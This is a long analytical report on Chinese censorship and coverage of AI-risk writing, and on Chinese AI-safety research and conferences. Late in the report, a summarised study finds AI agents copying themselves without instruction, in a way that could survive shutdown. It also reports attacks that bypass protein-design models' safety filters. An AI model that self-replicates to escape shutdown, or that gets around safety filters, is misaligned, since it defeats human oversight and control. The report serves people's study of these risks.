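### The Sanders panel and state media

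In April 2026 Chinese media could report a foreign warning about AI without having to cut an attack on China from it. The warning came from a public discussion that US Senator Bernie Sanders held on whether AI threatened human existence. It lasted about 75 minutes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). The researchers Max Tegmark and David Krueger took part, and two Chinese scholars joined online, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

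Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) describes Sanders' event on AI with American and Chinese scientists as a break with the view, common in both American parties, that the two countries are in an AI race. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the investor Marc Andreessen had criticised the invitation to Chinese scientists. Sanders replied that if the two presidents could meet, so could leading scientists (Semafor, *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI*, 2026).

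Duff reports that a prominent Chinese commentary on the event appeared on several sites. It emphasised Sanders's fears for human survival and his proposal for a treaty like the Cold War nuclear agreements. Xue's institute, Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (2026), described the discussion in English as a joint warning about a "shared global challenge". A week later it published a transcript of the questions and answers.

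The panel's message was as bleak as Amodei's. Xue said that the international community had been "not very effective" in dealing with threats from AI, according to Responsible Statecraft. But Sanders wanted to work with China, while Amodei wanted to keep chips from it. That contrast suggests that Chinese editors are more wary of texts that treat the Party as an enemy than of predictions of human extinction. The panel also included two well-known Chinese scholars, which made it a domestic story.

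At about the same time, the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* published an article on human extinction, *AI末日论* ("AI doomsday theory") (Zhang, 2026). It opens with the worse ending of "AI 2027", in which an AI system kills almost everyone to make room for solar panels and robot factories, and keeps a few people as pets. Zhang then quotes sceptics at length and cites a survey of about 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% were worried about threats to human existence.

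Zhang never mentions the race between the United States and China, and leaves the American committee out of the better ending. In Zhang's account of that ending, countries put more resources into regulation and safety research. Some of this framing may have come from the British journal *Nature*, which Zhang quoted.

Duff lists The Paper and one state-backed think tank as the only state-affiliated bodies to pick up the four essays, so Zhang's article adds a third. An opinion piece in China Daily (2026), a state-owned English-language paper, was more dismissive. It complained that "AI doomers" credited AI with "insidious agency" when it was only doing what it was programmed to do.

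### Why do editors cut China out?

Self-censorship best explains the substituted words. Replacing "CCP" with "large state entities" saves no space, and a writer who found politics boring would have no reason to do it. The early study also attributes the cuts mainly to writers who feared losing their accounts or worse. Duff agrees that individual contributors or editors probably made the cuts, because the originals are freely accessible in China and some Chinese sources discuss the rivalry openly.

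Editors can have other motives for their choices. An outlet that wants a short, exciting article may keep the dates and cut the diplomacy. Other outlets then spread the same cuts by republishing the article, as happened with AI Era's timeline. The percentages in Duff's study are based on the number of articles, which may be larger than the number of separate editorial decisions.

**Readers' tastes** may matter too. Duff suggests that people who follow technology care more about what AI will do than about relations between governments, which would help explain why "Superintelligence Strategy" got only six articles. The Zhihu thread is evidence against this, since China's role was one of the main things users wanted to discuss. But they disliked how the scenario portrayed that role, and an editor might cut such passages to avoid annoying customers. One reader of the early study commented that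 talk of stolen weights would strike Chinese readers as more "China bad" noise.

General optimism about AI is a poor explanation, because editors who wanted to please optimists would be unlikely to run AI Era's headline about AI taking over the world. Asterisk cites a 2026 Stanford report in which more than 85% of Chinese respondents saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, but Asterisk also warns that optimism and fear can look identical in a population that remembers the mass layoffs of the 1990s.

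State instruction is the least likely explanation for most of these cuts, because the versions vary so much. A general order would probably have stopped most articles on "AI 2027" from mentioning the rivalry, but about 60% mentioned it. Officials may still have told particular outlets to make cuts. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* reports that posts about self-driving car crashes drew wide attention online and were then censored, so posts about AI are not exempt from censorship.

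Evidence could distinguish some of these explanations. If the state gave an order, several outlets might change published articles at about the same time, or someone might leak the order. Researchers could detect such changes by saving each article on the day it appears and regularly comparing the online version with the saved copy. If editors cut politics because it bores readers, they should also cut criticism of Western governments. Wallstreetcn kept a long passage on how democracies might abuse AI but removed the entry on the Party, which suggests caution or patriotism rather than concern about boring readers. Interviews with editors could help separate those two motives.

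Coverage from outside mainland China would be a useful comparison. Another reader of the early study posted a column they had written on "AI 2027" for Taiwan's *Business Weekly*, a magazine over which mainland censors have no power. The writer warned about governments and companies racing each other but never said that the scenario was about the United States and China. One column proves little, but it shows that a writer can leave out the rivalry without fearing censors.

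### A few hundred readers or a million?

The early study found low engagement "across the board", while Duff estimated that Chinese coverage of the same scenario had probably reached more than a million readers. Most of the difference comes from what each study could count. The early study covered posts from the first few days and had no readership figures for AI Era, Sina Finance or The Paper, which were probably the largest outlets in its sample. Duff had another year of coverage and more than 20 articles to draw on.

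The phrase "across the board" was also too strong when the study appeared, because the Zhihu thread already had 155,480 views. Duff puts Zhihu discussions of "AI 2027" at nearly 200,000 views. If he counted the same thread, it gained fewer than 45,000 views in the following year, and most of the million views he reports came from elsewhere.

The estimate of a million readers is rough, because one person may view several articles or open one without finishing it. Even a million readers would be fewer than one in a thousand of WeChat's users. Duff's figures show that these essays reached a large specialist audience, but not that the wider public had heard of them.

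Business news can revive interest in an essay. Chinese outlets covered "Situational Awareness" again about a year after its publication because Aschenbrenner's hedge fund had made high returns.

### Does censorship show how seriously Beijing takes advanced AI?

The early study proposes using censorship as a signal of whether China's leaders see artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most mental work, as critical to national security. If they did, censors might block foreign forecasts about AGI more consistently and control domestic discussion more tightly, and officials might promote an approved message about China's AI abilities and ambitions. If texts like "AI 2027" kept circulating freely, AGI might not yet be a priority.

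One reader of the study objected that China's firewall works from a blacklist and often takes months to ban even popular new sites, so an obscure one may stay open because nobody has noticed it. Another suggested that censors can tell a prediction from a call to action, that the Party may want people to know about a danger that threatens China too, and that leaders might take AGI very seriously but discuss it only in private.

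In May 2026 Duff found that all four essays still appeared to be freely accessible, even though official attention to AI risk had grown. TC260 had added nuclear, biological and chemical misuse to its 2025 framework, and AI safety was reportedly on the agenda for the summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. Someone who watched only for the blocking of foreign essays would have missed that change. This is only a partial test of the proposal, which was mainly meant to detect a decision to race for AGI rather than growing concern about AI risk.

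The other two signs, tighter control and more uniform messages, have more ordinary explanations. The New York Times describes a government plan for AI to penetrate more than 70% of Chinese society by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and suggests that officials may be silencing pessimists because the government is promoting AI as an economic engine. Both signs could therefore mean that officials want people to buy self-driving cars, even if no one in the leadership expects superintelligence.

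The share of articles that mentioned US-China competition was 60% for an essay from 2025 and 18% for one from 2026. This difference does not show that censorship tightened, because the two essays give China very different amounts of space. To measure a change, researchers would have to follow the same texts on the same outlets over time, and record separately what writers left out and what platforms or officials later removed.

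## What do censors remove, and what do they leave?

Chinese censors usually leave up technical warnings about AI and individual complaints about lost jobs. They are more likely to remove attacks on surveillance and internet controls, posts by critics with large followings, and anything that might bring people together to protest. Editors who cut references to the Communist Party from translated essays on AI are probably trying to avoid censorship.

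Nobody publishes a full list of what censors forbid. Political scientists have worked out the limits from deleted posts, leaked instructions and a survey of journalists. Most of this evidence dates from before AI risk became a common subject in China.

### How a post disappears

Platforms do most of the censoring, because the government holds them responsible for what users post. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) reports that companies may be fined or shut down for ignoring official guidelines, and that individual sites employed up to 1,000 censors each. Officials also send companies detailed orders. Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) notes that 718 orders sent to the video platform LeTV between 2017 and 2020 have leaked.

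Companies do not always obey censorship orders at once, because a platform that deletes a popular discussion may lose users to a rival that leaves it up. *Who not what* (Gallagher and Miller, 2021) uses leaked records from Weibo to show that Weibo's owner, Sina, and its competitor Tencent sometimes delayed or ignored orders to gain an advantage.

The first check comes when a user submits a post. King, Pan and Roberts described the possible outcomes in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China* (2014). A site might publish the post immediately or hold it for review, and a reviewer could delete it before anyone else saw it. If censors objected to a published post, they removed it within 24 hours. The site could also block the user's account, and one site told a user that the block was permanent.

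Simple filters search for banned words, and users get round them by substituting words that look or sound similar. For example, many wrote "river crab" to refer to the official policy of a "harmonious society", because "river crab" sounds like "harmonious" in Chinese.

Platforms now use AI for much of this checking. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), an essay for Carnegie by the Hong Kong democracy activist Nathan Law, describes systems that scan text, photos and video in real time. The software removes or flags suspect material, and human reviewers decide the unclear cases.

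Private messages go through filters too. In September 2025 a microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. A WeChat user then sent a colleague a joke about immortality. The message appeared on the user's computer but vanished from their phone, and the colleague never received it.

Law also describes a weakness that scholars call the "authoritarian data problem". The more thoroughly a state suppresses dissent, the fewer examples it has to train software to recognise dissent. Users also keep inventing new code words, such as Liu Wei's "East Big" for China. Law's essay relies on other people's research and on leaked documents, and it gives no error rates.

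Filters also block harmless material by mistake. HRIC describes a WeChat blogger who could see no logic in why harmless comments were automatically rejected. Tencent's QQ Space apparently even blocked a clip from a ceremony for the Party's 105th anniversary. A post about AI may therefore disappear even if no one objected to its argument.

Weibo's leaked instructions tell human reviewers to delete some published posts, make others "secret", and report certain users to the authorities. Platforms can also block searches for a term to make posts harder to find, or suspend an account.

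### Criticism and collective action

The 2013 study by King and colleagues is the starting point for most later research on what censors want. Because researchers can't retrieve a post once it is deleted, the three political scientists wrote software that downloaded posts before censors could reach them, then repeatedly checked whether each post was still there.

The software collected posts from 1,382 Chinese websites during the first half of 2011. King and colleagues chose 85 topic areas, ranging from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular video game. They gathered 3,674,698 posts on these topics and randomly selected 127,283 for closer analysis.

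Censors removed about 13% of social media posts overall. The rate was somewhat higher for the topics the researchers chose, which people were actively discussing. A topic's political sensitivity made less difference than one might expect. Censors removed 24% of posts on topics the researchers had rated highly sensitive, 17% on medium-sensitivity topics and 16% on low-sensitivity ones.

Timing turned out to matter more. King and colleagues found 87 sudden surges in posting and traced each to an event. They classed an event as having "collective action potential" if it met one of three conditions:

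- it involved a protest or an organised crowd outside the internet;
- it concerned people who had organised such action before;
- it involved the kind of nationalism that had led to protests in the past.

Censors removed a larger percentage of posts during surges about collective action events than at other times in the same topic, by an average of 27 percentage points. During surges about government policies, the percentage removed averaged 1 point lower than at other times, and during surges about other news it averaged 4 points lower.

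King and colleagues also checked whether a post's stance on the government affected its chance of removal. Censors removed about 80% of posts on three events, whether the posts attacked the government or defended it: Ai Weiwei's arrest, protests in Inner Mongolia, and a bombing in Fuzhou by a man angry about housing demolition. One deleted post condemned the bomber and praised the government's record on compensation. On the one-child policy, corruption and food prices, censors removed only about 10% of posts, again regardless of stance. A post that called the one-child policy "brutal" stayed online.

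Censors could treat even a health rumour as dangerous. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, people in Zhejiang province rushed to buy salt because they believed its iodine would protect them from radiation. Censors removed many posts about the rumour, although it had nothing to do with the government. King and colleagues concluded that the censors feared crowds acting on the word of anyone other than the state.

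They found two exceptions. Censors removed pornography and criticism of the censors at a high rate throughout the six months, whether or not there was a surge.

The software could not detect self-censorship or posts that filters stopped before publication. The study also did not cover arrests or threats, and fear of arrest may keep people from writing posts that censors would have deleted. King and colleagues thought the discussions they could not observe were probably the ones the government cared about most.

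### Was the tolerated criticism invited?

Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, challenged the claim that criticism makes no difference. They reanalysed the aggregate data from the 2013 study and found that a significant portion of the sampled posts coincided with official consultations, in which the government asks the public to criticise its policy proposals. King and colleagues had grouped this invited criticism with unsolicited criticism.

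This could make censors look more tolerant than they are. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that half of the critical posts responded to an invitation, and that censors removed 2% of those and 10% of critical posts overall. They would then have removed 18% of the uninvited criticism, nine times the rate for invited criticism. An average can therefore hide a penalty for criticism, but the main finding would still hold because 18% is far below 80%.

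Gueorguiev and Malesky also studied censorship directives and worked through a statistical thought experiment. They concluded that "a more conservative version" of the original thesis was warranted. The danger of collective action still explains much of what censors remove, but the evidence no longer supports the claim that criticism has no effect of its own.

*The Dilemma of Criticism* points to a related problem in the later experiment by King and colleagues. Three of the four collective action events in that experiment also challenged one-party rule: self-immolations in Tibet, protests in Xinjiang and the case of Ai Weiwei. Censors might have been reacting to that challenge rather than to the risk that a crowd would gather.

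*The Dilemma of Criticism* (2018) separates the two with invented news events. About 60 Chinese journalists and editors rated each event's political sensitivity from one to seven. Small changes in wording altered what was at stake, so a corruption scandal, for example, might involve a township official or a member of the Politburo.

The journalists expected censors to block challenges to the Party's leading role and to tolerate complaints about poor public services. They thought censorship was far more likely when a story combined the two. The sample is small, and the results show what journalists expect rather than what censors do. But those expectations matter because journalists who think a story is too sensitive may never write it.

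### Does it matter who is speaking?

Gallagher and Miller argue that censors often care more about the author than the content. Their main evidence comes from a whistle-blower at Weibo, who leaked 8,427 log entries that staff had used between 2011 and 2014 to pass instructions from one shift to the next. Gallagher and Miller analysed the entries from 2012 to find what led Weibo to report a user to the government.

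References to a user's influence were the strongest predictor that Weibo would report them, followed by references to "extreme" content. Weibo was also more likely to report people when an entry mentioned reposts or language that might incite others. It made no significant difference whether the post concerned collective action, the government or local corruption.

Government manuals on managing public opinion follow the same reasoning. In one manual's count, 305 users wrote 5,047 of the 7,584 posts that were each shared more than 500 times during some 30 controversies in 2011 and 2012. An official could therefore change much of the national conversation by winning over or silencing a few hundred people. The manuals recommend trying persuasion first.

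These findings are compatible with the 2013 study because King and colleagues counted deletions, while Gallagher and Miller counted reports to the authorities. In March 2012, when users claimed that the television host Yang Lan had become an American citizen, Weibo told staff to delete posts by "small users" and report the "big" ones.

Later events also suggest that the authorities worry about influence. According to Freedom House, rules introduced in July 2023 require independent writers and celebrities with more than 500,000 followers to register under their real names, and some closed their accounts in response. A record of loyalty does not guarantee safety either. Hu Xijin, a nationalist commentator and former editor of the state-run Global Times, stopped posting online for over a month in 2024 after writing about a Party resolution on the economy. Analysts concluded the authorities had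 punished him for departing from the Party line, according to Global Voices' *China's top nationalist influencer Hu Xijin silenced for over a month* (2024).

Margaret Roberts, one of King's co-authors, later distinguished three ways in which censorship works. New Books Network's summary of her book *Censored* defines them:

- **Fear** means threatening to punish people who spread or read information.
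- **Friction** means making information cost more time or money to find.
- **Flooding** means publishing other material to distract or confuse people.

Friction and flooding steer people elsewhere without making the censorship obvious, as Roberts explained in an interview with Farrell, *China is weaponizing online distraction*. In a talk summarised in Stanford FSI's *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*, she compares friction to a tax. Someone determined to read a blocked foreign website can usually find a way, but most people have no reason to make the effort. Counting deleted posts therefore misses part of the system. A critical article may stay online for years and have almost no readers because it never appears in search results.

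### Four posts about AI

None of these studies was about AI, but each suggests how censors would treat posts about it. The table applies their findings to four examples.

| Post | King and colleagues: could it lead to collective action? | *The Dilemma of Criticism*: does it challenge Party rule? | Gallagher and Miller: is the author influential? | Roberts: fear, friction or flooding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
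| Technical paper on loss of control | Stays | Stays | Stays, but a famous author may attract attention | Little need for any of them, as few people will read it |
| Complaint about layoffs | Stays, unless workers are protesting | Stays, as a complaint about performance | Stays if the author is unknown | Flooding with good news about AI |
| Call for drivers to strike | Removed, along with other posts about the strike | Removed, because collective action is a separate danger | Hidden if it incites others, and the author reported | Friction for readers, fear for organisers |
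| Attack on state surveillance | Stays, unless it criticises censorship | Removed | May stay if the author is unknown; a prominent author is reported | Friction for readers, fear for prominent critics |

**Loss of control** is the easiest case, because all four approaches suggest that censors will leave the paper alone. State media publish such warnings too. *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translates a September 2026 Global Times report in which Anthropic researchers warned that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The website of another state newspaper, *Guangming Daily*, republished the report under the headline "Doomsday Warning". A warning about an American company's technology does not challenge the Party or encourage protest. It would be harder to predict how censors would treat a paper claiming that the Chinese government could not control its own AI.

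**Complaints about jobs** also mostly stay online. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) strongly criticizes Chinese censorship but accepts that people can discuss job losses and scams, especially if they present them as problems for responsible government. Zhihu users' doubts about the Beijing arbitration ruling are one example.

That tolerance depends partly on the author and the mood. In September 2025 the CAC began a two-month campaign against posts that stir up negative emotions, including claims that hard work or study is useless. The New York Times (2025) described the campaign as censorship of pessimism and despair. Someone who writes that AI has made a university degree worthless could easily be targeted by such a campaign, even without criticising the Party or calling for a protest.

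The Standard's *China bans negative finance writers as stock market sinks* describes a similar two-month campaign in 2021 against finance posts that officials considered harmful to the economy. Weibo later banned the well-known economist Ren Zeping, who had called on the central bank to print money to pay for subsidies. A famous economist who predicts mass unemployment from AI is therefore probably at greater risk of censorship than a translator who complains about losing work.

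Censors can also remove complaints that become too popular. That may be why they removed the posts about self-driving car crashes, although road safety is the kind of performance problem the surveyed journalists expected them to let people criticize. This explanation fits Gallagher and Miller's emphasis on posts that spread quickly.

**A call to strike** is more dangerous. When taxi drivers in Hangzhou stopped work in August 2012, Weibo's logs show that it told staff to let the news circulate, but to hide posts that incited others or appealed to other cities, and to report the original author. King and colleagues would have expected censors to remove everything about the strike. If drivers went on strike against robotaxis today, this precedent suggests that users could read about it but not invite drivers in the next city to join. But one instruction from 2012 is weak evidence, and the rules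 may have become stricter since.

### Lao Dongyan and the "AI island"

The four approaches differ most on criticism of surveillance. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, has criticised surveillance in public for years, so her case is a useful test.

In 2019 Lao objected to facial recognition in Beijing's subway. In May 2022 censors deleted a Weibo post in which she attacked surveillance under the zero-Covid policy. Two days later she spoke out again, urging China's highest judicial authorities to pay attention to the privacy risks of big data, according to FORUM-ASIA's *China: academic critic of COVID-19 tight surveillance censored on social media*. That September, a month before a Party congress, her followers found her account empty. Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post* that Lao had more than 400,000 followers and that it was unclear how or why the posts had disappeared.

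Lao continued to take part in public debate. In October 2023 she warned that Weibo's plan to display popular users' real names could turn online abuse into offline violence, according to Global Voices' *New policy requires Chinese influencers to display their personal information on Weibo* (2023).

Lao drew the harshest response in the summer of 2024, when she criticised the government's proposal for a national internet ID. She wrote that the IDs were "like installing monitors to watch everyone's online behavior" (Voice of America translation, carried by USAGM). The post disappeared, and according to the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 (2025), Weibo suspended her account and blocked searches for terms such as "national Internet ID". She also faced online harassment, and Wang reports that state media attacked her.

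Lao had not called for a protest, so her post seems to contradict the collective action theory. But the internet ID was itself a way of controlling what people do online, so her criticism of it comes close to criticism of the censors, a category that King and colleagues found censors removed at all times.

Her large following may explain why she lost her account as well as her post. Biometric Update's *China censors online criticism of digital ID plan* called her the most high-profile victim. But many less prominent users lost their comments too, and a blocked search term affects everyone, so censors were evidently trying to suppress discussion of the subject as well as silence her. In Roberts's terms, the blocked searches created friction for ordinary users, while the suspension gave other professors a reason to fear speaking out.

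Wang also reports that the state censored articles on AI unrelated to facial recognition or IDs. These included calls for the government to allow foreign AI tools, questions about whether China was becoming an "AI island" cut off from the rest of the world, and warnings that AI would lower the quality of creative work.

The first two subjects have something in common with Lao's post. Foreign AI tools are unavailable partly because China restricts access to foreign websites and services, so an article on the "AI island" can easily become one about internet controls. The warning about creative work is harder to explain, because it resembles the complaints about jobs that censors usually leave alone. Wang does not say who wrote the articles or how many people had read them, either of which might account for the difference.

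It is also unclear how often such articles disappear. China Digital Times, a site that documents Chinese censorship, added 31 deleted articles on all subjects to its archive in September 2026. The archive holds only a small fraction of what disappears each day, according to *Deleted articles added to China Digital Times' 404 archive in September 2026* (2026). An archive of deleted articles also cannot show how many similar ones stayed online.

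Official figures are much larger, but they mostly count things people make with AI, so they don't show how censors treat opinions on AI risk. The CAC announced in September 2026 that a campaign against the misuse of AI had removed more than 5.61 million items and led to action against over 49,000 accounts. According to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), the targets were fake news, impersonation, violent or vulgar material and content that harmed minors.

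### Does quiet mean consent?

China has no visible movement against AI comparable to the one in the United States. One explanation is that most people there like the technology. In a KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69% of Chinese respondents said the benefits of AI outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans.

Wang, a human rights researcher, attributes the quiet to "control, not consent". In the United States, unions oppose the use of AI against workers, environmental groups fight data centres, and parents sue chatbot companies. Wang argues that comparable groups cannot act in China because the government has crushed independent organisations, imprisoned human rights lawyers and silenced labour activists since Xi came to power in 2012. People can complain online about a fraud or a lost job, but they have no independent union or campaign group to take up the complaint. In 2023, Shanghai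 police questioned a man who had dressed as a surveillance camera for Halloween.

The survey and Wang's argument could both be right, because the survey measures what individuals think, while Wang explains why those who object cannot act together. The 69% may sincerely like AI, and the other 31% may have no way to organise. If the sample represents China's internet users, who numbered about 1.05 billion in 2023, the 31% would be more than 300 million people. Some of them were presumably undecided, but that is a large number of people to have produced so little visible opposition.

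King and colleagues noted in 2013 that people in China may not express themselves freely in surveys, and fear of answering honestly could inflate the Chinese figure. But fear alone is unlikely to explain the gap with the United States. About half of those who gave a favourable answer would have to have been hiding their real view for the true figure to be 35%. That share seems high for a general question about technology, which is far less sensitive than one about Xi Jinping.

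Researchers can test for this with a list experiment. They give half the respondents a list of harmless statements and the other half the same list with one sensitive statement added, such as "AI does more harm than good". Respondents say only how many statements they agree with, so nobody has to reveal whether they agree with the sensitive one. The difference between the two averages is an estimate of the share of people who agree with it.

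Sincere answers may still reflect censorship. Someone who has read a hundred articles about AI and economic growth, and none about mistakes in facial recognition, can honestly report that the benefits seem greater. People may not notice that anything is missing. The political scientist Zirui Yang proposes, in a paper that PoliSciData's *Censoring the Small Stuff* summarises, that citizens come to see censorship as normal when it extends beyond obvious political threats to more ordinary content. A list experiment would not correct for censorship's effect on sincere opinions, because it reveals the opinions people hide, not those they would hold with better information.

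To estimate that effect, researchers could show some of the deleted articles to a random group of respondents and compare their answers with everyone else's. They could also ask narrower questions. "Do the benefits outweigh the risks?" covers translation apps, driverless taxis and police cameras, and people may welcome the translation apps but object to the police cameras. But researchers can't reliably predict from a questionnaire how many people would join a campaign against AI at work if independent unions were free to start one.

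## Where do Chinese scientists raise AI risks?

Chinese scientists publish their most detailed findings about AI risk in English-language technical papers, which mainly other specialists read. To reach officials or the Chinese public, they write for Chinese-language periodicals or speak at conferences in China, usually in more general terms. The best known of these conferences is the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. In July 2026, Xi Jinping spoke there in person for the first time and referred to the danger of people losing control of AI.

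### Technical papers in English

Researchers often post a paper on arXiv, a free online archive, and submit it to an international conference. Its reviewers want a new method or a result that others can check, so they prefer a finding that an attack worked 70% of the time to an opinion about how fast China should develop AI.

Concordia AI has counted these papers for several years. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) reported an average of 6 frontier AI safety papers a month over seven months, then nearly 15 a month over the six months to spring 2024. The 2026 edition counted 57 in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

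The 2024 count left out safety research on smaller models, so it understated the total. The recent figures are for single months, and a conference deadline can make one month unusually busy. They also don't show whether safety's share of Chinese AI research has grown, because that would require counting all the other papers.

The number of research groups has also grown, though the count depends heavily on the definition. In 2024 Concordia AI called a group "key" if one of its researchers was among the last two or three authors on at least three papers. Authors listed last usually guide the work. Eleven groups qualified, down from 13 in October 2023, because Concordia AI had raised its standard. By 2026 it listed 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored about one paper in ten.

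Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* summarises several papers from the summer of 2025. In one, researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory tested whether AI agents would copy themselves without being told to. They built two scenarios that gave an agent a reason to copy itself. In the first, a computer system came under heavy load, and a copy could help monitor it. In the second, the agent's computing resources shrank.

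The researchers divided replication into four stages. The agent had to recognise that the situation called for action, form an intention to copy itself, make a working copy, and check that the copy had achieved its purpose. More than half of the 21 models they tested showed a tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication". The researchers chose situations in which copying would be useful, so this result doesn't mean that half of agents in ordinary use copy themselves.

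The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) offers a common reassurance, suggesting that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by switching it off, blacking out the internet and detaining those responsible. The result matters here because an agent that had already copied itself to another machine might survive being switched off.

A team at South China University of Technology worked on protecting open-weight models from tampering. Anyone can download these models and train them further, so an attacker can train one to stop refusing dangerous requests. The team taught a model to answer such requests with something harmless and irrelevant. Asked how to build a bomb, it might explain how to make coffee. If an attacker then trains the model to comply with harmful requests, it loses its general ability to follow instructions and becomes much less useful.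 The method did better than other defences on several benchmarks.

In a third example, from biology, researchers from three Chinese universities, Stanford and Princeton tested AI models that design proteins. They collected 429 toxins and viral proteins that laboratories had confirmed as harmful, then tried to make the models reproduce them. Their attacks succeeded up to 70% of the time despite the models' safety filters.

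In 2024 Chinese researchers wrote most often about alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend. They wrote much less about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* included interpretability, agent security and AI for science in its 2026 selection of new papers.

### Chinese-language periodicals and expert committees

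*Study Times* is the Central Party School's newspaper for Party officials and scholars. In 2025 it published an essay by Han Honggui, dean of computer science at Beijing University of Technology, on AI and cyberattacks. Han explained that attackers can use AI to keep changing a malicious program's code so that defences that look for known code miss it. Concordia AI found the essay technically sophisticated but noted that Han proposed using AI to strengthen defences rather than ways to curb its misuse. Officials could follow that advice without restricting any Chinese developer.

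In the American journal *Science*, a group of Chinese legal and industry experts warned of "extreme risks" from the misuse of open-source models. The group included the lead drafters of two unofficial proposals for a national AI law and employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek. They suggested "a more cautious approach" to the most advanced open-source models and urged Chinese developers to be more open about how they make frontier systems safe.

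Leading Chinese AI companies rarely publish safety results for their models. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine of these companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and September 2026. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of the models, and for only nine at or before launch. Companies may also test in private. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, cites a report that DeepSeek runs internal tests for frontier risks without publishing the results.

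Two articles are too few to show that Chinese periodicals are generally milder than foreign ones, and a more recent article is evidence against it. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that advanced AI might pursue unintended goals and endanger humanity's existence. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports Sheehan as saying that no equally authoritative outlet had used stronger language about existential risk. *Qiushi* did not call for AI development to slow down.

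Scientists also write jointly through expert committees. At a meeting in March, Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance presented a draft outline for a report on frontier AI risk (World Internet Conference, 2026). More than 50 experts from around the world took part, including Xue Lan of Tsinghua University.

Members and the conference's organisers must be able to accept the wording of such a report. According to Concordia AI, an earlier proposal from a committee of the same conference recommended cross-border testing, early warning and emergency response, all within a UN-centred framework. The Chinese government also wants the UN to lead on AI, so the scientists could recommend fairly ambitious safety measures while supporting official foreign policy.

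### The World AI Conference

The World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) is a trade fair, a diplomatic occasion and a scientific meeting. Its most prestigious sessions are the opening ceremony, the Main Forum that follows it and the plenaries. In 2025 it also had over a hundred smaller forums. Concordia AI counted 16 on AI safety and governance that year and 15 the year before, so the subject had a steady but modest place in the programme. According to Sixth Tone, AI applications had the most forums in 2026, followed by computing power.

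Speakers on the main stage do sometimes talk about loss of control. In 2025 Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, warned that AI was starting to improve itself. He said that once AI ran its own training, it would develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He added that countries and companies that rushed to deploy AI might gain a temporary advantage but would probably weaken human oversight.

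Zheng had briefed the Politburo on AI three months earlier and had not previously spoken in public about frontier risks. The speech doesn't prove that he gave the Politburo the same warning, and he devoted only one slide to safety and governance. Still, someone the leadership had recently chosen to explain AI evidently felt able to give this warning at a conference backed by the premier.

The 2025 conference also had its first plenary explicitly about safety. Shanghai AI Laboratory presented its safety work at another plenary, on science. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, proposed five levels of AI ability, with stricter safety requirements at each level. A system at the fourth level, which could outperform 99% of human experts in many fields, would need to be able to reflect on its own behaviour.

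In 2026 Xi gave the conference's keynote for the first time in its nine-year history. Until then, foreigners had known his longer speeches on AI only from official summaries of Politburo study sessions. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that the speech contained Xi's first known mention of "loss of control" (失控) in connection with AI specifically. In January he had used the phrase at a study session about future technologies in general.

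Arcesati doubts that Xi meant quite the same thing by "control" as foreign safety researchers do. Like *anquan*, the word has several official meanings, including a preference for domestic technology. The day before the speech, an essay in a leading Party journal defined human control broadly enough to include preserving people's own judgement. But Xi also distinguished "inherent" risks from secondary ones, which Arcesati reads as a possible sign of concern about flaws in the models themselves.

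Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, noticed that Chinese leaders used to mention safety briefly towards the end of a speech, while Xi gave it a prominent place in his. Xi also called for an early warning system. Lu thinks China may be taking the risk more seriously because its models are now close to the frontier, or it may want to reassure foreign customers and governments.

Samm Sacks of New America, who attended, describes the difference between the main stage and the side rooms. Leaders gave their speeches in a separate building across the street from the crowded exhibition hall. Officials and academics there used careful language and set out broad aims that companies would try to interpret. In the smaller forums, participants asked more practical questions about AI agents:

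- Should an agent have legal status and be liable for damage?
- Should a humanoid robot carry an identity number from the factory to the end of its life, so that people can monitor it?
- What standards should apply when agents from different countries deal with one another?
- How can people consent to the use of their data when an agent keeps finding new uses for it?

Concordia AI's own forum deals more directly with frontier risks. In 2024, former Baidu president Zhang Ya-Qin, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Gao Wen, Zhou Bowen and Zeng Yi discussed safety research, testing and international cooperation there, according to Concordia AI. In 2026, the speakers included Bengio, Zhou, Xue Lan, the American scholar Alondra Nelson and Amandeep Singh Gill. They discussed open weights, global governance and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build more capable AI.

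That year Concordia AI also used WAIC to launch a new version of a platform that tests leading models for dangerous abilities. In August it reported that some of its risk measures had risen severalfold. That spring it had found that protection against misuse was improving but protection against loss of control was not.

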